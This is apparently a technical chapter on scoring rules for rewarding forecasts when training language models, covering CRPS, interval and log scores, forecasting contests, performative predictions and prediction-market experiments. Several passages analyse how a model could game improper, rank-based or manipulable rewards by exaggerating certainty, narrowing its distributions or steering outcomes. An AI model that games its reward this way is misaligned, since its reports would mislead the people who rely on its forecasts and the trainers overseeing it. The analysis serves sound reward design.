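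Many people would rather have the shortest interval that contains the outcome with probability 90%, but no score elicits it in general. Suppose one forecaster spreads probability 0.9 evenly between 100 and 110 thousand units, and another spreads it evenly between 100 and 120 thousand. Both spread the remaining 0.1 evenly between 120 and 150 thousand. Their shortest 90% intervals are 100 to 110 and 100 to 120. A third forecaster mixes the two beliefs, giving the second a very small weight. The range from 100 to 110 now contains slightly less than 0.9, so the shortest interval is 100 to 120. But expected penalties change continuously with the weight. If the first forecaster strictly prefers to report 100 to 110, the third does too when the weight is small enough, even though that is the wrong interval for the third's belief.

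This matters little for symmetric beliefs with a single peak, because their shortest interval is also the equal-tailed one. The two can differ a lot when a belief is lopsided. Suppose the most likely number of faulty units is zero and the chances fall off exponentially, with a mean of 100. The shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 230, while the equal-tailed one runs from 5 to 300 and leaves out the most likely outcomes. A trainer who asks a model for "the narrowest 90% range" but applies the interval score is rewarding the equal-tailed interval instead. Brehmer and Gneiting left open whether some score could elicit the shortest interval if beliefs were limited to mixtures of bell curves.

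An organiser can also fix the interval's width and ask where to place it. The tolerance reward from the previous section elicits this placement, and Brehmer and Gneiting prove that it is essentially the only formula that does.

### Adding up the thresholds

An interval gives two quantiles but doesn't show how probability is distributed between them. For the factory, both the honest 90% interval and the honest 50% interval run from 100 to 200 thousand, and neither shows that 150 thousand is impossible. To reward the whole distribution, Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, returned to yes/no questions. An organiser could secretly pick a threshold, read off the probability that the forecaster's distribution gives to outcomes at or below it, and score that probability. A forecaster who does not know the threshold should be honest at every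 possible one. But the payment would depend heavily on an arbitrary pick, so Matheson and Winkler add up the scores over every threshold.

With the Brier score at each threshold, the sum is the CRPS. Write $F(t)$ for the probability that the forecast gives to outcomes up to $t$, and $\mathbf{1}\{t\ge y\}$ for 1 if the outcome $y$ is at most $t$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(t)-\mathbf{1}\{t\ge y\}\big)^2\,dt.$$

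For the factory, the honest distribution has $F(t)=0.6$ at every threshold from 100 thousand up to 200 thousand. Each of these is the threshold question from the first section, with an expected Brier score of 0.24. Thresholds outside that range add nothing because their answers are certain, so the expected CRPS is 0.24 times the range's width of 100 thousand, or 24 thousand units. A point forecast counts as a distribution with all its probability at one value, so its CRPS is the absolute error. The table gives scores in thousands of units.

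| Report | If 100 ships | If 200 ships | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with probability 0.6, 200 with 0.4 | 16 | 36 | 24 |
| 100 or 200, equally likely | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Bell curve, mean 140, standard deviation 49 | 24 | 38 | 29 |
| 100 for certain | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| 140 for certain | 40 | 60 | 48 |

Matheson and Winkler split the expected score into two parts. The first is the squared gap between the report and the belief, added up over thresholds, and it is zero when the report is honest. The second measures how spread out the belief is, and only better information can reduce it. For the factory, the second part is 24 in every row. The bell curve has the right mean and standard deviation but still scores 5 worse than the honest report, because it spreads probability over figures the forecaster knows are impossible.

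Gneiting and Raftery give a second formula for the same score, which is easier to compute when the forecast is a list of sampled numbers. If $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|.$$

The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome, and the second subtracts half the average distance between two draws from the forecast. When 100 thousand units ship, the honest forecast's first term is 40 and its second subtracts 24, which leaves 16. The one-half is needed to make the honest forecast score best on average. If nothing were subtracted for spread, the best report for the factory would be 100 thousand for certain. If the full average distance between draws were subtracted, the best report would give 200 thousand a probability of 0.45, so the forecaster would be rewarded for exaggerating the uncertainty.

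Adding up pinball losses over all quantile levels gives half the CRPS, so an average of interval scores at several coverage levels can approximate the CRPS. Brehmer and Gneiting note that the COVID-19 Forecast Hub and the M5 retail sales competition collected forecasts as sets of quantiles, which organisers can score with such an average.

### Near misses and tails

For a full distribution, the log score is the logarithm of the density that the forecast gives to the exact outcome, so the rest of the forecast doesn't affect it. Suppose 150 thousand units ship. Two forecasters each spread probability 0.05 evenly between 149 and 151 thousand. One spreads the rest over the remainder of the range from 140 to 160 thousand, and the other puts it between 490 and 510 thousand. They get the same log score, but their CRPS values are about 2 and 313. According to Gneiting and Raftery, the statistician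 José Bernardo defended this property in 1979, arguing that only the probability close to the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions, while atmospheric scientists wanted scores that give more credit to forecasts whose probability lies nearer the outcome.

Rewarding the probability that a forecast places within some window around the outcome is improper. Gneiting and Raftery tested this rule on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast was a bell curve centred on the average of five computer simulations, with a standard deviation equal to the simulations' spread times an adjustable factor. The simulations' spread was too small, with typical errors about 1.55 times as large. A factor of 1.62 gave the best CRPS, and 2.41 gave the best log score. Under the window rule, with a window of one millibar either side of the outcome, the best factor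 was 0.02, which makes the forecast nearly certain.

The gap between 1.62 and 2.41 arises because the log score penalises extreme misses more heavily than the CRPS does. In some cases the five simulations happened to agree closely and were wrong, and the log score penalties were so large that widening every forecast improved the average score. A bell curve for shipments with a mean of 140 thousand and a standard deviation of 30 thousand shows the same difference. An outcome of 290 thousand, five standard deviations out, gives a log score of −16.8 and a CRPS of 133. At 440 thousand, twice as far out, the log score is −54.3 and the CRPS is 283. The CRPS roughly doubles with the distance, while the log score penalty more than triples and would grow even faster further out.

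Because the CRPS is mild, it gives a forecaster little reason to report rare outcomes. If the factory had only a 1% chance of shipping 200 thousand rather than 100 thousand, the honest forecast would have an expected CRPS of 0.99, and a forecast that gave 200 thousand no chance would have 1.00. A model could ignore such risks throughout training and lose hardly any reward. Under the log score, the same forecast would receive an infinite penalty the first time the factory shipped 200 thousand. A trainer who cares about one end of the range can give its thresholds more weight, as Matheson and Winkler suggest, and the score stays strictly proper as long as every threshold keeps some weight.

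Scoring densities also lets a forecaster raise the score without any new information when the record is rounded. If the factory reports whole thousands, a forecaster can concentrate the probability for each thousand in a spike one thousandth as wide. The density at every possible outcome then rises a thousandfold, which adds 6.9 to the log score. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem emerged in a 2005 forecasting challenge. Scoring the probability of each recorded value, instead of a density, avoids the problem, as does using the CRPS.

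### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues describe their goal for forecasts as "maximizing sharpness subject to calibration", and their simulation from the first section shows how much calibrated forecasts can differ. Each outcome came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that changed every time. One forecaster knew the mean, while the climatological forecaster knew only the long-run distribution. The "unfocused" forecaster blended the right curve with one shifted by 1 in a random direction. "Hamill's forecaster" gave each question to one of three students, two biased in opposite directions and one underconfident.

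| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the mean | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

Coverage does not distinguish these forecasters, but ranking them by width gives the same order as ranking them by the CRPS. Width works here only because all four have nearly the right coverage. It can fail even when coverage is right on average, as it did in the simulation with calm and volatile periods, because a forecaster can be overconfident in some cases and underconfident in others.

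That makes the principle hard to state precisely. Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, objected that Gneiting and colleagues had not defined calibration or an ideal forecast generally enough. Gneiting and colleagues had called the principle a conjecture, and had found forecasts that met one of their definitions of calibration while being sharper than the true distribution. *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) later added that forecasters should maximize sharpness based on the information available to them. A trainer who uses a strictly proper score can avoid much of this dispute.

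*Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy* (Cooke, 2022) raises a different objection. An expert who gives heads a probability of 0.5 on each of 100 tosses gets the same total score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, so the score alone would never reveal the mistake in the second case. Comparing forecasters would reveal it, because after 100 heads a rival who said 0.9 every time would have a Brier score of 0.01, against the expert's 0.25. Proper scores are better for ranking forecasters than for certifying a single one, and ranking is enough for GRPO.

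### Bins, floors and output formats

Few systems accept an arbitrary distribution. Many take probabilities over a set of bins, and the score then has to account for the order of the bins. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries*, had students spread 100 tokens over ten bins for the percentage of red balls in a cage, under a quadratic rule that extends the Brier score to several bins. A student who put every token on the right bin could earn \$50. A student who put every token on a wrong bin earned \$0, whether that bin was next to the right one or at the other end of the scale. The rule is proper, but it ignores how far the chosen bins are from the right one. Matheson and Winkler's method accounts for this distance by scoring the cumulative probability at each boundary between bins. The result is the ranked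 probability score, a version of the CRPS for ordered categories.

Binned forecasts also lose detail within each bin. If the top bin is "200 thousand or more", a forecaster who expects 210 thousand and one who fears 2 million can submit identical reports. The score may also no longer be proper if the organiser converts bins back into numbers. Suppose the bins for the factory run from 60 to 160 thousand and from 160 to 260 thousand, and the scorer places each bin's probability at its midpoint, 110 or 210 thousand, before applying the CRPS to the exact outcome. A forecaster who believes the upper bin has probability 0.4 gets the best expected score by reporting 0.36, because shifting probability downward partly offsets the error from using midpoints.

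Floors have a similar effect. To stop the log score from reaching minus infinity, an organiser with ten bins might mix every forecast with a uniform one, keeping 90% of the reported probability and adding 1% to each bin. A forecaster who believes a bin has probability 0.5 should then report 0.544, so that the mixed forecast comes out at 0.5. One who believes a bin has a 0.1% chance and one who believes it has a 1% chance should both report zero. The floor keeps a single very bad score from dominating the average, but the reports no longer distinguish between probabilities of 1% or less.

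Samples are another restricted format. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose among numerical futures generated by a separate time-series model. It submits 25 of these as the distribution, each counting for 4%, and scores them with a variant of the CRPS. Even 25 independent draws from a perfect distribution would have a 78% chance of including nothing from its top 1%. A small sample can also change which forecast scores best. If the scorer treats the sample as the whole forecast, the spread term compares each draw with itself as well as with the others, so it reduces the penalty by too little. With two independent draws for the factory, a model scores best by drawing 200 thousand with probability 0.3 instead of 0.4. With 25 draws the best probability is 0.396, and leaving out the self-comparisons restores 0.4.

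Some designers deliberately use improper scoring rules. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, describes interval scores for an app in which people practise estimating. The scores are bounded so that one terrible answer cannot outweigh the rest, and users gain points whenever their interval contains the truth, because they found anything else confusing in testing. Someone practising for an afternoon will probably never discover how to score higher by reporting an interval they don't believe, but reinforcement learning searches for whatever raises the reward, so an improper score looks much worse for training a model.

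### How much more a number teaches

The CRPS scores a forecast at every threshold, but the hundreds of yes/no labels this gives for a single recorded number are far from independent. If shipments exceed 141 thousand, they must also exceed 140 thousand. Under a normal distribution with a mean of 140 thousand and a standard deviation of 30 thousand, the answers to those two questions have a correlation of 0.97.

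In the previous section's example, a model has to learn the average of a bell curve with a known spread. With large samples, a model that minimizes the CRPS extracts $3/\pi$, or 95%, of the information in each exact figure, compared with 64% for the best single threshold. One figure scored with the CRPS therefore gives as much information as 1.5 yes/no outcomes at the best threshold, or about seven at a threshold two standard deviations from the average. The advantage grows if the model must also learn the spread.

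For the factory, the exact shipment figure may be no more informative than a single threshold question. If the model already knows that shipments will be either 100 or 200 thousand, depending on whether the strike ends, every threshold in between has the same answer, and one question at 150 thousand provides as much information as the figure itself. If a trainer fills a batch with 64 threshold questions about one quarter's shipments, the whole batch depends on that one strike. If the less likely outcome happens, all the informative questions push the model in the same wrong direction.

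## When a forecaster gains by misreporting or by changing the outcome

A strictly proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy for a forecaster who wants the highest expected score and cannot affect the event. Many forecasters don't meet both conditions. Tournament entrants want to come first, most people dislike gambles, and a factory manager who forecasts shipments can change them by ordering overtime. The harm in each case depends on the target quantity.

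### Prizes for the best score

Suppose ten forecasters all believe that a strike has a 0.7 chance of ending, and the organiser gives one prize for the best Brier score. If they all report 0.7, they tie and each wins with probability 0.1. A forecaster who reports 0.99 instead beats the other nine if the strike ends, and so wins with probability 0.7. That report worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.29, but the prize doesn't depend on the expected score. Switching to the log score wouldn't help, because on a single yes/no question every strictly proper rule gives the best score to whoever gave the highest probability to what happened.

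Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own score, and found that they should typically exaggerate toward 0 or 1. Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, studied entrants who all share a belief and play to win. They found that with enough entrants, the equilibrium reports are all 0 or 1, in proportions that approach the true probabilities. In the strike example, seven forecasters report 1 and three report 0. Each wins with probability 0.1, and nobody gains by switching. The average report is still 0.7, but a single report isn't useful on its own because it doesn't show the shared belief.

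*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a real entrant who played this way. The winner of a 2017 college basketball forecasting contest modelled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Adding questions does not reduce the problem as much as one might hope, partly because one event can affect the answers to many questions. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a benchmark about American politics in 2025, with forecasts made before the 2024 election. A forecaster who answers every question as if one candidate were certain to win has about an even chance of an excellent score. An honest forecaster averages over both election results and will probably score lower than a forecaster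 who bet on the actual winner.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that independent questions don't guarantee honesty either. A forecaster who is far ahead gains by moving their reports toward the others'. For example, one forecaster might know that the likelier answer to each of 100 independent questions has probability 0.7, while the rivals know nothing and always say 0.5. Reporting 0.7 wins if more than 60 of the likelier answers come true, and reporting 0.6 wins if more than 55 do. The lower report therefore cuts the chance of failing to win outright from about 2% to 0.1%. The rivals also have a strong incentive to misreport, in their case by gambling. But the paper finds that two contestants will be roughly truthful if each is sufficiently unsure how good the other is.

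In a contest of point forecasts, a forecaster can gain from a tiny misreport. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that shipments follow a bell curve with a mean of 140 thousand and a standard deviation of 30 thousand. If nine report 140 thousand and the tenth reports 141 thousand, the tenth is closest whenever shipments exceed 140.5 thousand, which has a 49% chance of happening. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this outflanking in *WOMAC*. The others would then change their reports too. Frongillo and colleagues cite earlier work in which the reports of very many contestants spread out until their distribution resembles the shared belief.

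A contest on full distributions rewards slight overconfidence. If nine forecasters submit the bell curve they believe, with a standard deviation of 30 thousand, and the tenth submits the same curve narrowed to 29 thousand, the tenth has the best CRPS about 59% of the time. This is because most outcomes fall near the middle, where the narrower curve scores better. The tenth forecaster loses by a larger margin than it wins by, but the margin doesn't affect who wins the contest.

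### A lottery instead of a podium

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner deterministically can give every forecaster a strict reason to be honest. Their repair is to give the prize by lottery. Let $R_i$ be forecaster $i$'s score under a strictly proper rule that runs from 0 to 1, such as one minus the Brier score. With $n$ forecasters, $i$ wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n}\big(R_i-\text{average score of the others}\big).$$

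These probabilities add up to one, and the forecaster can influence only $R_i$. It therefore maximizes its chance of winning the prize by maximizing its expected score. In the strike example, reporting 0.99 against nine honest rivals now lowers the chance of winning from 10% to 9.2%.

Dividing each score by the total, instead of using subtraction, would also produce probabilities. But the total depends on the outcome, so forecasters would shift their reports toward the less likely outcome.

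The same fix works for means and medians of numbers if the organiser can put bounds on the quantity. It doesn't work for the log score, which has no lower limit. The drawback is that skill has little effect on who wins. With ten forecasters, even a perfect one facing the worst possible rivals wins with probability only 0.2. When there are many independent questions, Witkowski and colleagues instead run one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The probability that this picks the best forecaster approaches 1 as the number of questions grows.

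Srinivasan and colleagues know of no meaningful competition that has used such a lottery, and they attribute this to its randomness. They suggest scoring each forecaster against an accuracy-weighted combination of the other forecasters' predictions instead of the noisy outcome. This method picks winners deterministically, but they could not analyse its incentives directly.

### Ranks inside a training group

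GRPO also compares answers with one another, by subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward, but this does not create the harmful incentives of a contest. A rollout's report affects the difference only through its own score, as in the lottery, and every point of score counts equally. If seven rollouts say 0.7 and an eighth says 0.99, the eighth scores 0.07 below the group's average in expectation when the true probability is 0.7, so training makes that answer less common. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) also divides by the group's standard deviation, which weakens the parallel with the lottery because the standard deviation depends on the outcome.

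Rewarding rollouts by their rank within a group would recreate the contest. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) proposes such rewards for general language-model training, where scores from a learned judge can be unreliable. In one version, the best rollout in the group gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the rest get evenly spaced rewards in between. Applied to the eight rollouts above, this would give the report of 0.99 an average reward of 0.70 and each honest report an average of 0.47. Training would then push the model toward certainty, just as a reward for right calls does.

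Rank rewards do less harm when the target is a number. If the rewards are evenly spaced across ranks, the best point forecast is the median, because it is closer to the outcome than any given rival report at least half the time. For a bell curve, the median is also the mean. If the target is a distribution scored with the CRPS, and the model submits bell curves with the right mean, the best standard deviation under rank rewards is about 0.81 times the honest one. The model would report a standard deviation of 24 thousand instead of 30 thousand, and its 90% intervals would contain the outcome only 82% of the time.

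### Risk-averse forecasters

A risk-averse forecaster will give up some expected payment to avoid a very bad one. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.8, receives one dollar minus the Brier score, and values money by its square root. The forecaster then does best by reporting about 0.74 instead of 0.8. Risk aversion also affects reports of the other targets. In the factory example, where shipments will be either 100 or 200 thousand, a risk-averse forecaster facing squared error would move from the mean of 140 toward 150 to make the two possible losses more equal. Under the CRPS, the same forecaster would move the probability of 200 thousand from 0.4 toward 0.5. For point forecasts under squared error, a risk-averse forecaster still reports the mean if their beliefs are symmetric.

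The standard remedy is to pay forecasters with a chance at a fixed prize, a method that *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) put in a general form. The organiser computes the forecaster's loss, draws a random number, and pays the prize if the loss is smaller than that number. If the number is uniform between 0 and 1, a Brier score of 0.04 gives a 96% chance of the prize. Before the outcome is known, the chance is one minus the expected loss, so anyone who wants the prize does best by minimising expected loss, whatever their attitude to risk. The method works for probabilities, means, medians and distributions if the loss has an upper limit, but it fails if the forecaster has some other stake in the event.

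*The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009), the working version of that paper, includes experiments in which people reported probabilities closer to the truth under lottery payment than under the ordinary quadratic rule. The two methods did equally well when people reported a mean. In *Replication*, Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) also found that people reported probabilities more accurately under lottery payment when each person faced only one of the rules.

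The quadratic rule is easy to improve on, though. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students the probability that a red urn had been chosen and asked them to report it back for a chance at \$8. All the students heard that honesty maximized their chances of winning. One group also saw the exact chance of winning for each report. The table gives the share of reports that differed from the stated probability.

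| Information about the incentives | True probability 0.5 | True probability 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact chances shown | 25% | 53% |
| Exact chances, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 22% | 40% |
| No numbers shown | 24% | 20% |

Showing people the incentives made them less honest, and their false reports leaned toward 0.5. Measured risk aversion didn't predict who would do this. A likelier reason is that hedging barely lowers the overall chance of winning the prize. With a true probability of 0.8, reporting 0.7 lowers that chance only from 84% to 83%, while raising the chance of winning if the event doesn't happen from 36% to 51%. Some students wrote afterwards that they reported 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance either way. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, a reanalysis of the original data, confirmed that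 false reports leaned toward 0.5. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review the wider literature in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the most popular methods of asking for beliefs discourage honest answers.

None of this transfers directly to a language model in training. The average update follows the average reward, so a reward of 0.36 in the unlucky case gets no extra weight for being low. Paying by lottery would only add noise. For an honest report of 0.8, replacing the score with a win-or-lose draw more than doubles the variance of the reward without changing its average. But a trainer can create risk aversion by accident, for example by taking the square root of the reward, which would make 0.74 the best report for the model too. Hedging as the students did also lowers the average reward only slightly, in training as in the laboratory, so a model that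 starts out cautious may take many questions to unlearn the habit.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A public forecast can alter the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast $p$ and decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

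$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

The forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are each accurate once published, but they don't score equally well. The expected Brier score is 0.24 at 0.6 and only 0.09 at the other two, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict. A report of 1 scores best. It scares depositors into a run with probability 0.946, so its expected Brier score is 0.054. A strictly proper rule here therefore rewards a forecast that is both inaccurate and harmful.

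Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every strictly proper rule and that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring report almost never matches the probability it brings about. For yes/no questions, a specially designed rule can make the error as small as the organiser likes if the forecast's influence is limited. They also prove this is impossible with more than two outcomes, which is a reason against using distributions as the target in these settings.

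A model that trains on questions already resolved has no incentive to steer outcomes, because no rollout can change a recorded outcome. In live training, forecasts can change outcomes, but repeatedly refitting a model to the outcomes of its last published forecasts doesn't reward steering either. The process settles on an accurate forecast, though which one can depend on where the model happens to start. In the bank example, a model that starts just below 0.6 drifts to 0.1, and one that starts just above drifts to 0.9. Both end up with the same score, but in one case the bank probably fails. People do respond to machine predictions in this way. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), the AI's predictions became more accurate over five rounds of a choice task because participants adapted to them, although the system itself never updated.

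Sometimes no public forecast can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example in which a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid cases exceeds one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half therefore prevents the cases, while a lower one lets them happen. The remedy is to ask for two forecasts, one assuming distancing and one assuming none, because announcing them can't make them wrong. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead has forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. If each forecaster's reward is its own score minus a rival's, steering the world toward an easily predicted outcome raises both scores equally and leaves their rewards unchanged.

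### Pushing the outcome

Conditional questions don't stop a forecaster from influencing the event directly. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) mentions congressional staff, who may know how a vote will go and can also influence it. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models a trader who moves the price that a contract settles on.

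A trader's incentive to change the outcome depends on how much a small change raises the payoff. Suppose the outcome is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean exactly at the threshold, and a trader who already holds a contract can raise the outcome by 0.5. If the contract pays \$1 above the threshold, this raises its expected value from $\Phi(0)=0.50$ to $\Phi(0.5)=0.69$, a gain of about 0.19. If the payment instead rises linearly from \$0 to \$1 over a range of 20, the gain is $0.5/20=0.025$, so the trader gains nearly eight times as much from the yes/no contract for the same effort.

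That ratio depends on where the organiser sets the threshold and the linear range. If the threshold is more than about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, the push adds less to the yes/no contract than to the linear one. Narrowing the linear range from 20 to 4, centred on the average, raises the linear contract's gain to about 0.12, and with a range near zero it becomes effectively a yes/no contract. Widening the range reduces the rewards for manipulation and good information in the same proportion.

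Unlike a forecaster who holds a contract, one who earns a score gains from shifting the outcome only if the shift makes the outcome easier to predict. In the table, shipments follow a bell curve with a mean of 140 thousand and a standard deviation of 30 thousand, and the threshold is 140 thousand. Each entry is the improvement in expected score when the forecaster intervenes and then reports honestly, with numbers in thousands.

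| Target and score | Raise shipments by 15 | Make shipments certain |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, Brier score | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Yes/no, log score | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Number, squared error | 0 | 900 |
| Distribution, CRPS | 0 | 17 |
| Distribution, log of the density | 0 | No limit |

The last two rows follow from the expected scores of an honest bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{CRPS}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}},\qquad \text{log score}=-\ln\sigma-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e).$$

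As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, the CRPS falls to zero, so the forecaster can gain at most $30/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 17. The log score rises by 2.3 each time the forecaster cuts $\sigma$ by a factor of ten, without limit. A manager who holds shipments to within a few units of a target has gained nearly all the CRPS allows, but could still raise the log score by holding them to within a fraction of a unit. Scoring the probability of each recorded value also limits the gain. If the factory reports whole thousands, making the recorded value certain improves the log score by about 4.8, and further control adds nothing.

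### Choosing questions and reading the fine print

A forecaster who can't influence events may still be able to choose which ones to forecast. Predicting the base rate gives an expected Brier score of about 0.02 on an event with a 2% chance and 0.25 on a fair coin toss. Someone who answers only questions of the first kind will appear more skilled than an expert on close elections. Paleka and colleagues show that even on a fixed set of questions, the average score can undervalue skill at predicting rare events. In their example, half the questions have a 50% base rate and half have a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the other questions averages about 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others averages about 0.10 and ranks higher.

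The choice of units also affects scores on numeric questions. Recording shipments in single units instead of thousands multiplies the CRPS by 1,000 and lowers the log of the density by 6.9, even though the forecaster knows no more or less. GRPO cancels the constant shift in the log density but not the thousandfold difference in the CRPS, so one question in small units could dominate a batch. Organisers can require everyone to answer the same questions, or pay for improvement over a reference forecast. If the reference is a market price, a forecaster who copies it earns nothing.

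The organiser's choice of questions can give away answers. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a fair question in 2021, but a model that is given it in 2025 as a resolved question can deduce that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Questions written afterwards from news reports tend to be about things that happened, and Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could exceed 80% accuracy on one such set. Numerical questions have the same weakness. A company that closed early in 2025 had third-quarter revenue of \$0, but a question generator working from later news will rarely produce a question about it.

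Finally, a scoring rule rewards forecasts of what the organiser will record. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% for one automated method of resolving questions. If 3% of answers are reversed, the best report for an impossible event is 0.03, and a truthful report of 0 scores worse on average. Reading the resolution criteria closely can also improve a forecaster's score. For example, it may be unclear whether "shipments" includes 3 thousand units that customers returned. With the bell curve above and a threshold at its centre, the two readings give opposite yes/no answers about 4% of the time, and in those cases the whole score depends on which reading the organiser uses. If the target is the number or its distribution, the choice of reading changes the recorded number every time, but it changes the absolute error or the CRPS by at most 3 thousand.

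## Experiments with interval contracts and interval reports

We can calculate the best report under a given scoring rule, but people may not find it. Economists have tested whether they do in two kinds of experiments. In some, a group trades interval contracts, which pay a fixed sum if a number lands in a stated range and nothing otherwise. In others, each person reports an interval, or probabilities for several ranges, and receives a payment that depends on the outcome.

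### Trading against a formula

Suppose an organiser divides the factory's possible shipments into ten ranges and offers a contract on each that pays \$1 if shipments fall in that range. Together, the ten prices form a rough predictive distribution. In an ordinary market, a buyer must find someone to sell the same contract, which is hard with ten contracts and only a dozen traders. An automated market maker is a program that avoids this problem by always quoting a price for every contract. It adjusts its prices after each trade.

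The best-known version is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson designed. If traders hold $q_i$ contracts on range $i$, its price is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{q_i/b}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/b}},$$

where $b$ is the liquidity, a number that the organiser picks. With a higher $b$, it takes more money to move a price. Dudík, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities*, derive the cost of buying $s$ contracts on a range whose current price is $p$:

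$$b\ln\!\big(1-p+p\,e^{s/b}\big).$$

Say all ten ranges start at \$0.10 and the liquidity is 100. A trader believes the range from 140 to 160 thousand has a probability of 0.30 and buys its contracts until the price reaches \$0.30. This takes 135 contracts and costs about \$25. The other nine prices fall to just under \$0.08 each. If shipments land in the range, the trader collects \$135, a net gain of about \$110. Otherwise, the trader loses the \$25.

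This is equivalent to the log score, because the trader's profit is 100 times the change in the log of the winning range's price. That comes to $100\ln(0.30/0.10)=110$ if the trader is right and $100\ln(0.078/0.10)=-25$ otherwise. As with any strictly proper rule, the trader maximizes expected profit by moving the price to the probability they believe. A trader who believes 0.30 expects to make about \$15 by stopping at \$0.30, but only \$7 by raising the price to \$0.50.

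Rewarding a language model with its profits against this market maker would therefore train it on the log score. If all the rollouts on a question start from the same prices, those prices add the same amount to every rollout's profit, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's average. Like the log score, these profits would give the model no credit for near misses.

The organiser pays for the information, but can lose at most $b\ln N$ if all $N$ ranges start at equal prices, which is \$230 in this example.

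### Sales markets at Hewlett-Packard

*Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) reports the best-documented field test of interval contracts. Between 1996 and 1999, Chen and Plott ran twelve markets inside Hewlett-Packard, one on the size of a profit-sharing bonus and eleven on a product's sales in a coming month, usually three months ahead. Each market had eight to ten ranges, and the contract on the correct range paid \$1. Each had between 7 and 26 active participants. Most worked in marketing or finance, but Chen and Plott also recruited about five people per market from the company's research laboratories, who knew little about the sales but kept trade moving. Participants received contracts and cash at the start and traded with one another, without an automated market maker. Each market ran for a week and was open at lunchtime and outside working hours.

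To turn prices into a forecast, Chen and Plott averaged the prices over the last half of the trades, rescaled them to add up to one, and took the mean of the resulting distribution. Hewlett-Packard had an official forecast for eight of the twelve quantities, and the market was closer to the outcome for six of them. That isn't overwhelming evidence for the market, which would do at least this well 14% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The market's errors were also only slightly smaller, averaging 20% against 22% for the official forecasts. In three of the market's six wins, the two forecasts were nearly identical.

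The market did better at predicting which side of the official forecast the outcome would fall on. In all eight cases, it put more than half of its probability on the correct side, although in one case sales were 1,788 units and the official forecast was 1,786. The official forecast was also an unusual benchmark, because managers used it to set quotas and pay, which gave them a reason to aim for something other than accuracy. Chen and Plott also mention anecdotal evidence that the market's activity influenced some of the official forecasts.

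Chen and Plott also tested whether the full distributions were calibrated, meaning that 10% of outcomes should fall below their 10% points, 20% below their 20% points, and so on. The twelve outcomes were consistent with this, but with so few, the test could reject calibration at the 5% level only if the share of outcomes below some point differed from the stated share by at least about 38 percentage points.

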